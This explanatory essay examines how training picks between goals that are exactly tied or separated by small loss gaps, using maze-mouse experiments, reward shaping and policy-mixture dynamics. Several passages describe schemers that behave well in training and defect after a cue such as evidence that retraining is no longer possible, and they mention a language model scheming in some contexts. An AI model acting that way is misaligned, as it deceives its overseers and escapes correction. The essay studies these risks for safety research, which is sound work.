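# Exact ties and small loss gaps between the goals a trained AI might learn

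## How training shapes a goal, and what it cannot see

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing goals into them line by line. They score what a system does, adjust it so that the score improves, and repeat this many times. More than one goal will usually fit the resulting behaviour. Two such goals are in an *exact tie* when they lead to the same behaviour in every situation that training can present, so that no score can separate them. There is a *loss gap* between them when they lead to different behaviour somewhere in training and one of them scores better on average. A very small gap can look like a tie in practice, but more training of the same kind can sometimes make a small gap affect which goal the system learns, whereas it cannot break a tie.

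### Scores and updates

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated mouse in a maze. The mouse is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called *weights*. Its *policy* is the mapping from each situation, here the layout of the maze, to a probability for each possible step. Reaching a piece of cheese earns a *reward* of 1. The *return* of an attempt is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ^*t*, where *t* is the number of steps taken before the reward arrives and γ is a number between 0 and 1. A shorter route to the cheese therefore gives a higher return. The *training distribution* is the set of mazes used in training and how often each kind appears. The aim of standard training is to maximize the average return over this distribution.

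Other kinds of training use a *loss*, a number that training is meant to lower. For example, a language model learning to predict text has a high loss when it gives little probability to the word that comes next. Flipping the sign of a reward turns it into a loss, so "loss gap" can refer to a difference in either.

Networks are usually trained by *gradient descent*. A computer works out how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this on the next batch of examples. Reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards, has an extra difficulty because a reward at the end of a maze doesn't show which of the earlier steps were good. *Policy-gradient* methods deal with this by having the mouse pick its steps at random according to its own probabilities. The update then makes steps more likely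 if they came before a better return than usual and less likely if they came before a worse one. Suppose the mouse turns left at some junction 60% of the time, and on one attempt it turns right and reaches the cheese sooner than usual. The update slightly raises the probability of turning right at that junction. Because the same weights are used for every maze, it also slightly changes the probabilities at other junctions that the network processes in a similar way.

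This calculation uses the situation, the step and the return, but not the network's reason for taking the step, if it had one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what drives trained AIs, accordingly treats reinforcement learning as a selection process in which the computations that led to rewarded actions gain influence over later actions. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyzes an idealized case, a weighted mixture of fixed policies under noise-free updates. It proves that every policy with less than the best reward fades out, while among equally good policies, the one with the most weight early on increases its lead.

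### Cheese in the corner

Suppose the designers put the cheese in the top-left corner of every training maze. They want the mouse to go to the cheese, so that is the *intended goal*. "Go to the corner" is a *proxy goal*, a different goal that produces the same behaviour in training. The best route to the cheese is also the best route to the corner, so a cheese-seeking mouse and a corner-seeking mouse earn equal returns in every such maze, however many are added.

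The two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the top-right corner, lead to different behavior only when someone moves the cheese. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tested a mouse trained with the cheese always in that corner. When they put the cheese at a random spot, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They called this kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system stays capable in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Their best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the training levels always had a coin at the far right end. When they moved the coin, the trained player still dodged the obstacles but generally ran to the end of the level, ignoring the coin.

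A bad reward is a different problem from misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misspecification, in which the goal that developers give a model is an imperfect proxy, from misgeneralization, in which the model draws the wrong general lesson from its training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) goes further, with several examples of systems that learned an undesired goal even though the specification was correct. The mouse fits this description because its reward was only for cheese.

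If the reward did not favour the corner, *inductive bias* did. The term covers everything other than fit to the training signal that makes one solution more likely than another, including the starting weights, the network's architecture, the update rule and the order of the data. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, although training had never required it to choose between colour and shape. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents on objects such as a red cross and found that shape tended to carry over more strongly than colour. Networks therefore do not simply prefer colour, and their inductive bias is hard to predict.

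### What it means to say that the mouse wants the corner

Saying that a mouse "wants" a corner can either summarise its behaviour or describe what is inside the network. On the behavioural reading, a system has a goal to the extent that we can predict what it does by assuming it pursues that goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivation" in this sense and does not claim that any part of the network is shaped like a motivation or a belief.

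Psychologists have long used a behavioural test of this sort on real animals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes how an experimenter moves the water in a maze to a new place. If a rat with little training stops going to the old place, this counts as evidence that its goal was water and that it was not acting out of habit. The corner-running mouse would fail this test for cheese. But it finds its way to the corner in mazes it has never seen, which a memorized series of turns cannot explain, so "it pursues the corner" predicts its behaviour better than either alternative.

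Better predictions do not always pick out a single goal. The CoinRun player's habit of running right could also have been a pursuit of the tall wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour "move right". *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises a much broader doubt. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or would any cheese do? Would it still come if it could eat the cheese only later? One can go on adding such questions, and the paper concludes that goal-directedness has no objective measure. That seems too strong for present purposes. Even if there is no answer to what the mouse's goal is, we can still determine whether two named goals, cheese and corner, call for different steps in a given maze.

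The structural reading requires looking inside the network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the Langosco networks, trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. About halfway through its calculations, the network produces 128 grids of numbers, and eleven of these tracked the position of the cheese. To test whether these eleven grids affected the mouse's moves, they replaced the values in them with values from another maze. The swap changed the mouse's most likely step at a fork between cheese and corner in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 grids to a high value often sent the mouse toward the corresponding part of the maze.

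So a network known for running to the corner also had a working mechanism for finding cheese. It went to the cheese in roughly seven in ten of the 5,000 mazes that forced a choice, and three simple distances, such as how far away the cheese was, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. A real network can pursue both the cheese and the corner, each under its own conditions, so it may be a mistake to ask which one it pursues. Candidate goals are idealizations, even when an argument treats them as a list from which training must pick one.

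Behaviour can also mislead in a more worrying way, because a system with the wrong goals may behave well when good behaviour happens to serve those goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason to combine behavioural tests with a study of the network's internals. The other is that a system may fail at a task for lack of skill, so its failure is weak evidence about its goals.

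### Reward-seekers and schemers

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes several kinds of model that would all do well in training. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. One model might want gold coins, as intended. A *reward-seeker* wants the reward itself and collects coins to get it, like an employee who enjoys good performance reviews for their own sake. A *schemer* performs well in training in order to gain power later and pursue its own goals, like an employee who wants good reviews to get a raise and eventually a nicer house.

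Carlsmith illustrates a schemer with a robot that is being trained to go to place A but would rather go to place B. If it goes to B during training, the updates will change its goal, so it goes to A until training is over and then heads for B. This example was hypothetical, and in 2023 Carlsmith had no naturally arising case to cite. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a more recent and much milder example. It describes Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, as rarely scheming in general but scheming in certain contexts for values related to animal welfare.

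Carlsmith denies that the structure of training on reward guarantees a reward-seeker. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely but leaves open which internal objective produces them, as in the mouse's case. Which objective the AI has matters a good deal once training ends. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers reward-seekers notably safer in many ways than classic schemers, whose aims require control over the whole world's resources.

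Some situations would distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer. For example, if developers credibly offer a high reward for a harmful act, a reward-seeker will accept, while a schemer may decline to avoid being detected. Whether the two are tied depends on whether training includes such situations.

### One maze in ten thousand

In a variant of the mouse example, the cheese lies somewhere other than the top-left corner in one maze in ten thousand. Such a maze is a *distinguishing case*, where the two goals call for different behaviour and earn different reward. The cheese-seeker earns its point, while the corner-seeker gets nothing unless the cheese happens to lie on its way. Ignoring the discount for long routes, the cheese-seeker averages 1 and the corner-seeker at least 0.9999, so the loss gap is at most 0.0001.

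That number is tiny, but it means the reward itself now favours cheese. If the cheese were always in the corner, the reward would not separate the two goals, and something else would determine which one the mouse learned. Now the question is whether the reward favours cheese strongly enough to make the mouse learn that goal. About a hundred mazes in a million have the cheese out of place, and nearly all of these favour the same goal, so longer training or a more careful method could in principle make use of them.

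The hundred mazes may do very little. A run of only ten thousand mazes has about a 37% chance of containing none of them. When one does turn up, its effect on the weights mixes with *noise*, the random variation that comes from which mazes and steps the training happened to sample. Learning by trial adds another difficulty, because a mouse that already runs to the corner will do so in these mazes too and earn nothing. The update can then make those steps a little less likely, but it can't reinforce going to the cheese unless the mouse happens to reach it. Inductive bias may also favour the corner, and training may stop while the policy's return is still more than 0.0001 below the best attainable, a shortfall called *slack*. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing mazes and found that standard training still produced corner-runners until the share reached about one in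 ten, a thousand times the figure here.

A gap favours whichever goal earns more reward, which may not be the one the designers intended. If a coding system can earn extra reward by satisfying faulty tests, the intended goal of writing correct code is at a disadvantage. Carlsmith notes that a schemer has to do extra reasoning about when to behave and when to defect, which might reduce its performance. If this reasoning doesn't lower its reward, the schemer may be tied with a model that has the intended goal. If it lowers the reward a little, there is a gap against scheming, and the size of that gap becomes important.

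The thesis to test has two parts. In an exact tie, the training data contain no information about which goal the system will acquire, so inductive bias and chance determine it. In a small gap, the data contain some information, but noise, slack or a strong enough bias toward the higher-loss goal can keep it from determining the outcome.

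## When two goals are exactly tied in training

For the training data to contain no information about which of two goals a system will acquire, the goals have to produce the same behaviour in a strict sense. Take one policy, π_A, that pursues goal A, and another, π_B, that pursues goal B with equal skill. The goals are in an exact tie when

π_A(*a* | *x*) = π_B(*a* | *x*)

for every action *a* and every input *x* that training reaches with positive probability. Here *x* is everything the system observes before it acts, including whatever it remembers of earlier steps, and π(*a* | *x*) is the probability that it then takes action *a*. The condition about skill matters because a goal does not settle behaviour by itself: a clumsy cheese-seeker and a deft one take different steps.

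A mouse visits more places during training than the two finished policies would, because it makes many wrong turns as it learns. Suppose two goals call for the same route to the cheese but different ways back after a wrong turn. The finished policies would behave identically, because they would never take a wrong turn. A mouse that is still learning would, though, and it could get more reward by recovering in one way than in the other, so these goals are not tied.

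*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar effect in reward learning, where an algorithm infers a reward function, a rule that assigns points to each step, from data such as an expert's demonstrations. If the expert always acts optimally, even unlimited demonstrations don't show how it would behave in states it never visits. If it sometimes takes worse actions, and is less likely to take an action the worse it is, enough demonstrations reveal its policy in every state it can reach.

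### Equal behaviour and equal loss

Two goals in an exact tie always have the same expected loss. For a task with a single step, the expected loss of a policy is

*L*(π) = Σ_x *p*(*x*) Σ_a π(*a* | *x*) ℓ(*x*, *a*)

where *p*(*x*) is how often input *x* comes up and ℓ(*x*, *a*) is the loss for taking action *a* there. Putting π_B in place of π_A changes no term in the sum. In a maze the same substitution works one step at a time. The two policies face the same starting positions and act with the same probabilities, so they reach each next position with the same probability, and so on to the end. Every possible path is then equally likely under both, and their average returns are equal. The argument only requires that the loss depend on what the system outputs and not on what happens inside it.

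Equal loss does not imply a tie. Two image classifiers might each mislabel one picture in a thousand, but a different picture. Both have an error rate of 0.1%, but developers could separate them by counting one of the two pictures double. No such reweighting can separate goals that are exactly tied, because the sum above is equal for every choice of ℓ. Conversely, if two policies have equal expected loss for every possible ℓ, they must be tied. If they acted differently anywhere, some ℓ would penalize only one policy's action there, so their expected losses would differ.

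Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a similar definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which is about getting AI systems to report what they know. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. Two mice that choose differently between equally short routes would count as different policies under the earlier definition, but their choices don't make the goals any less ambiguous in Friedl and colleagues' sense.

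Friedl and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. The program could learn to report whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would conclude. If the engineer is right about every training snippet, both goals lead to the same labels in training. They lead to different labels only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method may produce any agent that is optimal on the training distributions, it may produce one with the wrong goal. The proof doesn't establish how likely that is. It also wouldn't apply to a method with a strong enough inductive bias towards reporting the truth, because such a method could not produce every optimal agent.

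### Cases that only look tied

If the cheese is out of its corner in one maze in a million, and the mouse trains on 100,000 mazes, the probability that the cheese is never out of place is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 0.90. The record of a run in which it never was would look exactly like the record of a run with a true tie. But the goals would not be exactly tied, because the definition covers every maze that training can present, including those that didn't come up. In a run of ten million mazes, about ten would have the cheese out of place, and the chance of none would fall to about 1 in 22,000.

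The developers might instead collect 100,000 mazes once and keep reusing them. If none of those mazes happens to have displaced cheese, the two goals stay tied for as long as the developers train on that collection, even though its source could have produced mazes that separate the goals. A claim that two goals are tied should therefore specify whether it refers to the fixed collection or to its source.

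Two systems can also give the same answers with different confidence. The usual loss for a classifier is *cross-entropy*, which for each example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the right answer. A classifier that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.010, and one that gives it 0.999 has a loss of about 0.001. Their answers match on every example, so they are equally accurate, but training still favours the more confident one.

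This mistake is easy to make with language models, which assign a probability to each possible next word. A program usually picks a word at random according to these probabilities, but at *temperature zero* it always picks the most likely one. A model that gives a word a probability of 0.51 then looks the same as one that gives it 0.99. A small difference can also look large, because moving from 0.49 to 0.51 can change the answer.

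*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* reports a case of this kind, in which a language model answered about half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". On questions with the label A, Alice tried to answer correctly and Bob refused. Reinforcement learning on these questions raised Alice's share to nearly all of the answers, so accuracy should have roughly doubled. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next word, accuracy rose only from 0.40 to 0.63, apparently because always picking the top word had magnified small imbalances in the original mixture. In preliminary runs with ordinary random sampling, it rose from 0.30 to 0.60. Checking for a tie therefore requires comparing probabilities, not just top answers.

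Two models can give the same answers with the same probabilities and still have different losses, because the loss can include other terms. For example, developers might add 0.0001 to the loss for each word to discourage rambling. If two models reach the same conclusions but one writes 300 more words on the way, its loss is 0.03 higher. Writing those words is part of the model's behavior, so the two models behave differently, even though they look tied to someone who compares only their conclusions.

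In one common form of *weight decay*, developers add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which favours networks with small weights. Suppose two networks produce identical outputs on every input, but their squared weights add up to 1,000 and 1,200. With a penalty of 0.00001 times the sum, the second network's penalty is higher by 0.002, so training favours the first. The goals are still exactly tied because both networks fit the data equally well, and the penalty counts as part of the inductive bias.

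### Rewards that no situation could separate

Some pairs of reward functions lead to the same behaviour in training because they lead to the same behaviour everywhere. The simplest example is a reward function and the same function multiplied by two. In any maze, a mouse that gets two points for cheese has no reason to act differently from a mouse that gets one.

A less obvious example adds a bonus to each step. Let Φ(*s*) be any number attached to each state *s*, such as a rough measure of how close the state is to the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied bonuses of the form

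*F*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s*′, where γ is the discount. This is *potential-based shaping*. Over a whole attempt, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The γΦ(*s*₁) in the first bracket cancels with a term in the second, the γ²Φ(*s*₂) in the second cancels with a term in the third, and so on. This leaves only −Φ(*s*₀) and a last term, which discounting shrinks towards zero in a long attempt, or which designers can remove by setting Φ to zero where attempts end. The remaining −Φ(*s*₀) depends on where the attempt starts and not on anything the system does, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

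In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) contrasts this with a bonus that does change behaviour. In the example, a simulated bicycle loses a point for each move and gains 100 for reaching its destination. To speed up learning, the designers add three points for each move in the right direction. The bicycle now gains two points by moving forward and loses one by moving back, so it gains a point on every round trip and does better by circling forever than by arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that their simulated bicycle rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. With potential-based shaping, the bicycle would also lose the three bonus points whenever it moved back, so it would lose two points on each round trip, just as it did without the bonus.

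According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, potential-based bonuses are the only reward bonuses guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment. The paper also found that they can shorten learning considerably. So two reward functions can have the same best policy but differ a good deal in how quickly an AI learns from them.

Two candidate goals are rivals only if they would favour different actions in some possible situation. Reward functions related by scaling or shaping never do, so it doesn't matter which of them a system has learned. Skalse and colleagues identify other changes to a reward function that make no difference in the training environment but do make one elsewhere. For example, a lever might have two equally likely outcomes in training. One reward function gives 1 point for either outcome, and another gives 2 points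 for the first and 0 for the second. The lever is worth 1 point on average under both, so it is worth pulling in the same situations. If the first outcome instead occurs nine times in ten, the lever is still worth 1 point under the first function but 1.8 under the second. A nearby button that gives 1.5 points under both functions would then be the better choice under the first function, and the lever would be better under the second.

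These two functions are tied in training but reward different behavior outside it. The difference can be very large. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment responds differently to an action, you can pick any average reward for that action and some reward function equivalent in training will assign it. Their proof relies on rewards that can depend on an action's outcome, as with the lever, and not only on the situation and the action.

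### Gold coins and gold cupcakes

In *On “slack” in training (Section 1.5 of “Scheming AIs”)*, Carlsmith (2023) adds to the gold-coin example that coins are the only gold things the AI meets in training. A model that wants gold things in general then does just as well as one that wants gold coins. The case meets the definition above if the two models are equally skilled and training cannot present anything else that is gold. The second condition is easy to violate by accident. For example, a gold-coloured door handle would distinguish the models if only one of them would stop to collect it, whether or not the developers noticed.

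The example separates the variety of situations in training from the amount of slack in training, which are easy to confuse. Carlsmith compares low-slack training to a financial firm that immediately fires anyone who falls behind in making profits. Such a firm would still keep the model that wants gold things in general, because that model never falls behind. Models that sometimes go after red things, or that waste a lot of time thinking before they go for the coins, would be at risk.

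A new situation would tell the two gold-seekers apart, for example one where gold cupcakes are easier to get than gold coins and only coins earn reward. Carlsmith calls designing such situations *mundane adversarial training*, "mundane" because it is limited to situations in which developers can actually place the model. They can add cupcakes to a simulation, but it is much harder to find out this way what a model would do if it really were beyond their control, or if the date really were ten years later.

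### A schemer waiting for a cue

Suppose a schemer behaves exactly like a model with the intended goal until it observes a certain cue, such as conclusive evidence that its developers can no longer retrain it. If training never presents the cue, the two models behave identically on every training input, so their goals are exactly tied. The tie matters because the models could act very differently after the cue, but that difference has no effect on the tie itself.

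The schemer must also never mistake anything else for the cue. If one training input in a million fools it, and it loses reward by misbehaving on that input, there is a small loss gap against scheming. Developers could try to widen this gap by forging cues. A forged date would expose a schemer that believes the dates it is given, but not one that reliably recognizes forgeries.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* includes an experiment that used a year as the cue. After reinforcement learning on questions marked 2025, a language model improved on those questions but still underperformed on ones marked 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 questions improved its answers for that year but not for 2027. While training covered only 2025 and 2026, a policy that would do badly on 2027 questions was tied with one that would always do well. The model underperformed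 because the researchers had first trained it on scripted answers. The experiment shows that later training can leave such a policy in place, but not that ordinary training would create one.

Whether a schemer's extra reasoning about when to defect breaks the tie depends on where the reasoning happens. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the reasoning is part of its output, so the two policies differ on training inputs and are not exactly tied. They may still earn the same average reward if only the final answer is rewarded. But developers could also score the written reasoning or penalize its length, an option they would not have in a true tie.

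Reasoning inside the network is harder to penalize, because a standard language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each word it reads or writes, whatever the calculation is about. If a check for the cue fits within that amount without disturbing anything else, the schemer's outputs can match the other model's exactly, and the tie remains. If the check uses capacity that would otherwise have made the answers a little better, there is a loss gap. There is also a gap if time passes in the environment while the model thinks. With a discount of γ = 0.99 per step, a model that thinks for one extra step before collecting the same coin gets a 1% lower return. Carlsmith's time-wasting coin collector similarly ends up with fewer coins, so it can survive only if training allows some slack.

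### Whether any real training run contains an exact tie

One can object that exact ties are an idealization. Two goals that differ at all would hardly ever lead a real network to exactly the same probabilities on millions of inputs. Real training data are also messy, and may well include a gold door handle somewhere. A language model also usually gives every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so if it writes some of its own training inputs, almost any text could turn up. An exact tie that requires zero probability may then never occur.

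The objection is probably right about most real training runs, but it matters less than it seems to. Imagины two runs could start with the same weights and use the same random draws, with the cheese always in the corner in one run and a small probability *q* of it being elsewhere in each maze in the other. The runs would make identical updates until the first displaced cheese. The probability of a displaced cheese appearing within *N* mazes is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*, which is roughly *qN* when *qN* is small. The probability that the mouse ends up running to the corner can therefore differ between the two kinds of training by at most that much. If *q* is one in a billion and the mouse trains on a million mazes, the difference is at most 0.1 percentage points, so treating the near-tie as an exact tie is almost perfectly accurate. For a run of ten billion mazes, which would include about ten with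 displaced cheese, the same calculation gives no useful limit.

This reply works only for differences confined to rare inputs. If a model gives the right word a slightly higher probability than its rival does on every line of text, training samples the difference constantly, and it matters whether the difference is large enough to detect above the noise.

Near-ties allow the same failures as exact ties if training accepts policies that are slightly worse than the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider returns between 0 and 1 and suppose that distinguishing mazes make up a share α of training. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere then averages at most α below the best, as in the example of one maze in ten thousand. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it accepts this one, however badly the policy does later in a world full of distinguishing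 mazes. They note that the theorem shows only that this can happen, because it does not model inductive bias. They propose seeking out the mazes where the policy falls furthest short. They assume that such mazes are available for training, and acknowledge that other assumptions may be needed if none are.

Errors in real data can break the tie in favour of a goal the developers didn't intend. In that example, if the engineer who labels code makes mistakes with a learnable pattern, the program that predicts the engineer's verdict scores better than the one that reports the truth. Friedl and colleagues prove that in this situation every agent that is optimal under all conditions, as judged by the engineer's labels, will predict the engineer's verdict instead of answering honestly.

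## What decides between exactly tied goals

Bayes' rule gives a simple account of what happens when data cannot separate two goals. Let *A* and *B* be the candidate goals and *D* the record of what the system did in training. Then

P(*A* | *D*) / P(*B* | *D*) = [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] × [P(*D* | *A*) / P(*D* | *B*)]

The first factor on the right is the *prior odds*, or how much more likely *A* was than *B* before any data came in. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the data are under each goal. In an exact tie, both goals lead to every action with the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at their prior value. (A loss gap would let the data shift them.)

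Suppose an observer thinks a mouse has a 30% chance of learning to seek the cheese, a 10% chance of learning to seek the corner and a 60% chance of learning neither. The mouse then runs straight to the cheese in a million mazes, with the cheese always in the corner. That rules out the third possibility, so the first two rise to 75% and 25%. The odds between them are still 3 to 1, and another million such mazes would not change them.

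This calculation describes how an observer should reason, but the mouse's training does not carry it out, so something else has to play the role of the prior in training. One natural choice is the share of successful runs that would end with each goal if the developers repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh random draws. If nearly every run ends with a corner-seeker, something systematic about the procedure favours the corner, whereas an even split means that chance decides each run.

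### What plays the part of the prior

Several parts of the procedure can affect that share. The random starting weights may already respond a little more to position than to colour. The architecture may make position easier to compute. Weight decay favours whichever goal the network can pursue with smaller weights. The order of the mazes matters because early updates change the weights that later updates start from.

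Earlier training can strongly affect which of the tied goals an agent learns. Brown and Young trained some of their maze agents in two stages, each with its own goal object. If the second object is a red cross and nothing else in the maze competes with it, "go to red things" and "go to crosses" are tied during that stage. When the first object shared a feature with the second, such as its colour, the agents came to value the shared feature more, and they valued the new feature much less than they would have without the overlap. Swapping the two stages could significantly change an agent's final preferences. A language model's pretraining, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text, could have a similar effect, because the model already has many dispositions when reinforcement learning begins.

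The training data can also affect which of the tied goals an AI learns. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists training data, along with architecture, among the four components of inductive bias. Tied data don't show which goal is the right one, but they can make one goal easier to learn without rewarding it more. If busy wallpaper hides the outline of the cheese, the mouse may learn to find the corner first. Once it reaches the cheese every time, it has little reward left to gain by learning what cheese looks like.

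### Two tied policies and one that fails

The update rule is harder to picture as a source of bias, because it seems only to follow the reward. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* analyzes a case simple enough to solve. A model responds to each prompt by picking one of several fixed policies, and training can change only how often it picks each one. Policy *i* has the share

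*w*_i = exp(η_i) / Σ_j exp(η_j)

where η_i, its *logit*, can be any number. This formula, the *softmax*, keeps the shares positive and makes them add up to 1. Let *r*_i be the average reward of policy *i* in training and *R̄* the average over the whole mixture. Gradient ascent on *R̄*, in the limit of very small steps, moves each logit at the rate

dη_i/d*t* = *w*_i (*r*_i − *R̄*)

A policy's logit therefore rises if the policy does better than the current average and falls if it does worse. The factor *w*_i appears because changing the logit of a policy that the model rarely picks has little effect on the average reward.

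If the rewards are not all equal, worse policies fade out and the larger of two tied best policies extends its lead. A mediocre policy may gain ground for a while, but the average reward climbs towards the best reward and eventually exceeds the mediocre policy's.

The growing lead, measured as a ratio of shares, follows from a change of variables. Define *v*_i = exp(−η_i), which gets smaller as a policy's share grows relative to the others. Its rate of change is

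d*v*_i/d*t* = −(*r*_i − *R̄*) / *Z*, where *Z* = Σ_j exp(η_j)

On the right-hand side, only the reward differs between policies, so the values of *v* for two tied policies fall at the same rate and the difference between them stays constant. The ratio of the policies' shares, *w*₁/*w*₂, equals *v*₂/*v*₁. If this ratio is above 1, it grows as *v*₁ and *v*₂ fall by the same amount.

To illustrate these equations with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose three policies start with shares of 40%, 20% and 40% and have rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Setting *Z* to 1 at the start gives *v* = 2.5, 5 and 2.5, so *v*₂ − *v*₁ stays at 2.5 throughout. The rates of the three logits add up to zero, so the product of the three *v* values stays at 31.25. When the third policy's share has fallen to 1%, these two conditions put *v*₁ at about 0.35 and *v*₂ at about 2.85. The first policy's share is then about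 8 times the second's, up from 2 times at the start.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share at the start | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Share later, ordinary gradient ascent | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| Share later, replicator dynamics | 66% | 33% | 1% |

The last row uses a different update rule, the *replicator equation* from evolutionary game theory:

d*w*_i/d*t* = *w*_i (*r*_i − *R̄*)

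Here each policy's share, rather than its logit, grows by a percentage proportional to how far the policy's reward exceeds the average. Policies with equal rewards grow by the same percentage, so the 2-to-1 ratio never changes. According to the paper, this rule results from *natural gradient* ascent, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities.

Replicator dynamics therefore handle a tie the same way Bayes' rule does, unlike ordinary gradient ascent. Replicator dynamics and gradient ascent start from the same shares and use the same rewards, and neither policy ever gets more reward than the other. The difference between 8 to 1 and 2 to 1 comes entirely from the update rule, which makes the rule part of the inductive bias.

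The gap between the tied policies grows only while training is still removing a worse one, such as the failing policy here. If all three policies earned 1, each would earn exactly the average and no logit would move. So the mazes in which a mouse learns not to bump into walls could widen the lead of corner-seeking over cheese-seeking, even though avoiding walls has nothing to do with the choice between them.

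The paper leaves open whether the leading policy eventually takes over completely. In this model it does, which can be shown by extending the argument from the example. The product of all the *v* values stays constant, and the values for the failing policies grow without limit, so the product for the tied policies must shrink to zero. Since the differences among the tied policies' values are fixed, only the smallest *v*, which belongs to the leader, can shrink to zero. If several policies start exactly level in the lead, they take over together in equal shares. But the takeover is slow. In the example, each further tenfold drop in the failing policy's share roughly triples the leader's advantage.

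This analysis assumes noise-free updates. Real training samples a limited number of responses at a time, and the simplest policy-gradient method makes any rewarded response more likely. If two policies both earn a reward of 1, whichever one the model happens to sample becomes more likely to be sampled again, so a small early lead that arises by chance can grow into a large one. Subtracting the average reward from each response's reward removes this effect when all responses earn the same reward, because none of them is better than average. While some responses still fail, chance still affects which of the successful policies is reinforced more.

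### Does a language model behave like a mixture?

Training can change a neural network's policies as well as how often it uses them, so the theorem might not apply. The Alice and Bob experiment described earlier tests whether the theorem is still a reasonable approximation. The researchers built the mixture by training Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small language model from Google, on 1,500 scripted responses to 375 multiple-choice science questions. Every response began with the name Alice or Bob. On questions labelled B, Bob answered and Alice refused.

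They then applied reinforcement learning to 480 prompts with the label A, rewarding only correct answers, regardless of the name. Once the model was answering as Alice, its accuracy on A questions was 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, but its accuracy on B questions had fallen from 0.40 to zero. The two sets differed only in the label, so the model evidently could still answer the B questions. Training on B questions instead made it answer as Bob and reversed the pattern.

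Three other language models behaved the same way, including a version of Gemma with 27 billion weights, whose accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on one label and fell to zero on the other. In another variant, one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. The reward depended only on the final answer to B questions, which the Chinese-reasoning policy answered correctly. After training, the model reasoned in Chinese on 97% of B questions and 95% of A questions, up from around 40% on each.

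These results support the claim that worse policies die out, but they do not test ties, because Alice earned more than Bob on A questions. The paper's experiment with year labels comes closer to testing a tie. Its scripted responses came from three policies that answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones, in proportions of 80%, 15% and 5%. Reinforcement learning then used only questions marked 2025. The second and third policies tied because both answered these correctly, while the first failed by refusing.

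After this stage the model used the 2025 policy 81% of the time. If the tied policies had kept their original ratio of 3 to 1, the 2025 policy could not have gone above 75%. The result fits the prediction that the larger tied policy grows relative to the smaller one, but it is weak evidence. The model's actual starting shares may have differed a little from those in the scripts, and random draws could also account for a few percentage points. The smaller policy survived well enough to recover. In a second stage, the researchers trained on questions marked 2026, which only that policy answered, and its share rose to 96%.

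### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to reach a yellow line in a maze. The line appeared in random places during training, so neither colour nor shape was associated with a particular position. "Go to yellow things" and "go to lines" led to the same route in every training maze, and no one scripted either policy. When the mouse later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The test had 102 trials, leaving out those in which the mouse had to cross the line to get to the gem.

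With 102 trials, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the mouse clearly favoured the gem. Langosco and colleagues also report that the behaviour was consistent when they repeated the training with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random draws). These results could mean that networks of this kind are biased towards colour over shape.

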